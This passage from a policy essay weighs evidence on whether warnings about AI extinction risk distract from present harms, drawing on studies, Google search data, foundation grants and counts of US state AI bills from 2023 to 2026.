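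The participants also weren't editors, regulators or foundation officers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), in a short review of the dispute, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

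### How talk of extinction is supposed to distract

Testing the claim about institutions first requires an explanation of how the distraction is supposed to happen. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. The group has an interest in the debate, since Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

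In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

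Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of AI, since it both attracted investors and made more people worry. They are probably right about most of the money, but they leave out that people who worried about dangerous AI helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic, so their account understates how much fear contributed to the industry.

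Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but say that they dominate policy in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. They find little evidence that AI companies keep the discussion on the future. Google, for example, withdrew an image generator in 2024 when it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Former OpenAI employees also complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting risks to regulators. Swoboda and colleagues think a company that wanted to publicise danger would not silence its staff. But it might, because a company can talk freely about remote dangers in general while hiding its own specific failures.

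Their evidence about politicians is better because it concerns what a government did. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content, and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. If concern about extinction had drawn his attention from present harms, he would presumably have done the reverse.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because a politician who worries about future AI can respond with rules that help now. They accept that some distraction may occur. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so someone has to decide how much effort it gets. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported," which is weaker than calling them false. For several steps in the argument, they show only that nobody has produced the evidence.

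### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily for their conclusion on evidence that Erich Grunewald collected in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people concerned with extinction. He noticed that both sides had been making confident claims without checking them, and he looked at what had happened since extinction became a popular subject that spring.

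Grunewald started with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks. Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. He counted the British AI Safety Summit as some evidence for the critics, because three of its four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers and only one was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said they thought existing national and international bodies could deal better with the other harms.

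He then used Google search data to estimate whether interest in extinction reduced interest in other topics. General excitement about AI could raise interest in both, so he tried to remove its influence in his model. He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each topic's search interest usually varies.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of more interest in extinction | 95% range |
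|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For most of the 14 topics and people Grunewald tested, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Only copyright showed a clearly negative effect, but searches for it rose a good deal over the period, and most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI. The effect for "AI ethics" was slightly negative. Grunewald presented the results as weak evidence. His model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which he called inaccurate.

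Critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during the wave, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender saw sudden jumps. Foundations kept funding critics' organisations. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Timnit Gebru's institute, both larger than its earlier grants to them. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these awards might not yet have reflected any loss of interest.

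Some of this evidence is dated, since President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and follower counts are a poor guide to what regulators do. Critics may have gained followers because journalists writing about extinction needed someone to disagree. If so, their new audience may hear more about whether extinction risk is a distraction than about present harms such as false arrests. Grunewald himself came to think the question of distraction unimportant, arguing that people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to dispute about it.

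The most notable change of mind was Narayanan's. In 2023 he had helped write one of the best-known criticisms of the statement on extinction. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, he said it was a good time to admit "that I was wrong about the distraction argument." Their experiments were not the reason, since he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had said so in talks and podcasts. He distinguished between distraction of individuals and distraction of the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought events had not borne out either concern. Since Biden's order, he wrote, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

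Narayanan still regards AI as a normal technology, so he had no obvious motive to concede this, which gives it some weight.

### State laws in 2025 and 2026

American states write most of the country's AI rules, so their records are a good place to check whether concern about future risk has drawn legislators' attention from present harms. The number of AI bills has grown every year since the first wave of warnings. The 2026 figure below comes from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and the others from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The two organisations may count bills differently.

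| Year | AI bills introduced in the states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | MultiState |
| 2024 | Over 600 | MultiState |
| 2025 | 1,200 | MultiState |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 | Engine |

Most state AI bills fail. States enacted nearly 100 of the 2024 bills. In 2026, they had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws by 1 July, slightly behind the pace of 2025, according to a New York University centre's count in Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026).

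Many of these bills address present harms. By March 2026, legislators in 38 states had introduced 188 bills on deepfakes, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). FPF's *The State of State AI* lists health care and chatbots among the most common subjects of the 2025 measures that passed. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* names the same two subjects for 2026, along with prices set by algorithms. It also reports growing scrutiny of frontier models, the most capable systems. California passed the first law on catastrophic risk from such models in September 2025, and New York followed in December.

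So legislators took up frontier risk without dropping deepfakes and chatbots, which makes it hard to believe that concern about future risk stops work on present harms. It may still have reduced that work, because nobody knows how many more laws on present harms the states would have passed otherwise. Counting laws also gives a narrow rule about chatbots the same weight as a sweeping ban on discrimination. Engine, which represents startups, reports that broad laws covering many industries lost ground in 2026. Those were the laws most likely to help an applicant rejected by biased software. But the Trump administration had been trying to stop states from regulating AI at all, which is a more direct explanation than concern about extinction.

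Some critics worry more about which remedies people come to think possible than about how much attention present harms get. Tech Policy Press' *The siren song of AI safety* compares AI to the American prison system, where many reformers ended up asking for fairer procedures because they saw no chance of challenging imprisonment itself. Similarly, people who object to how AI companies take data and labour might end up able to demand only another audit. Counting laws would miss this problem, because an audit requirement would count as a success. The argument is plausible, but it applies just as much to audits for bias as to tests for dangerous abilities.

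### After September 2026

Most state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions before Jacob Coxon resigned that September, so the laws they passed cannot show the effect of the much greater alarm that followed. The sessions that begin in January 2027 will be a better test.

The warnings reached people who don't follow AI. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who had just taken her children to school when she saw the posts about extinction and stopped in the street. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll from the same month, most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

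But that belief was not new. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. If most people already believed in the danger and carried on as usual, new warnings might change what they talk about for a few weeks but little else.

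To find out whether deepfakes or wrongful arrests lost attention that September, somebody would have to count articles and searches on those subjects before and after Coxon's post, and allow for other news, as Eisensee and Strömberg did for disasters. Polls about extinction don't measure this. The warnings did prompt critics to publish a run of articles about surveillance, data centres and lost jobs, though many of these writers thought that nobody was discussing those subjects.

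### The complaint in reverse

Some people who fear extinction think that concern about present harms draws attention from the risk they fear. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* complains that groups with smaller concerns took over the name "AI safety" from people worried about human extinction. Others say the dispute over bias has turned Republicans against the word "safety," which they hear as a plan to control what chatbots may say, so they stop listening before anyone mentions catastrophe. The British and American governments both removed the word from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

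This complaint has even less evidence behind it than the original. Renaming an institute doesn't show that a government has stopped testing for dangerous abilities, and the British institute kept testing for them. Hoes and Gilardi's study design could help, since one group read only about immediate harms, but their article focuses on the effects of the extinction headlines. Still, if limited attention is the problem, concern about present harms should also draw attention from future risks, because a hearing on chatbots takes as long as a hearing on AI takeover.

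Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Participants therefore saw each message about three times and, unlike people in the Zurich experiments, could not rate them all highly.

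Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who still ranked them fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They point out that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and they want the public to demand rules against catastrophic risk, so the result did not favour their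 cause. But they measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw that worry as a reason for political action. They also ran the test almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation made the danger more concrete.

They advise people who fear a catastrophe to campaign on jobs and children, and to use the demand for regulation that this creates. If the advice is sound, those campaigners have a selfish reason to give present harms more attention.
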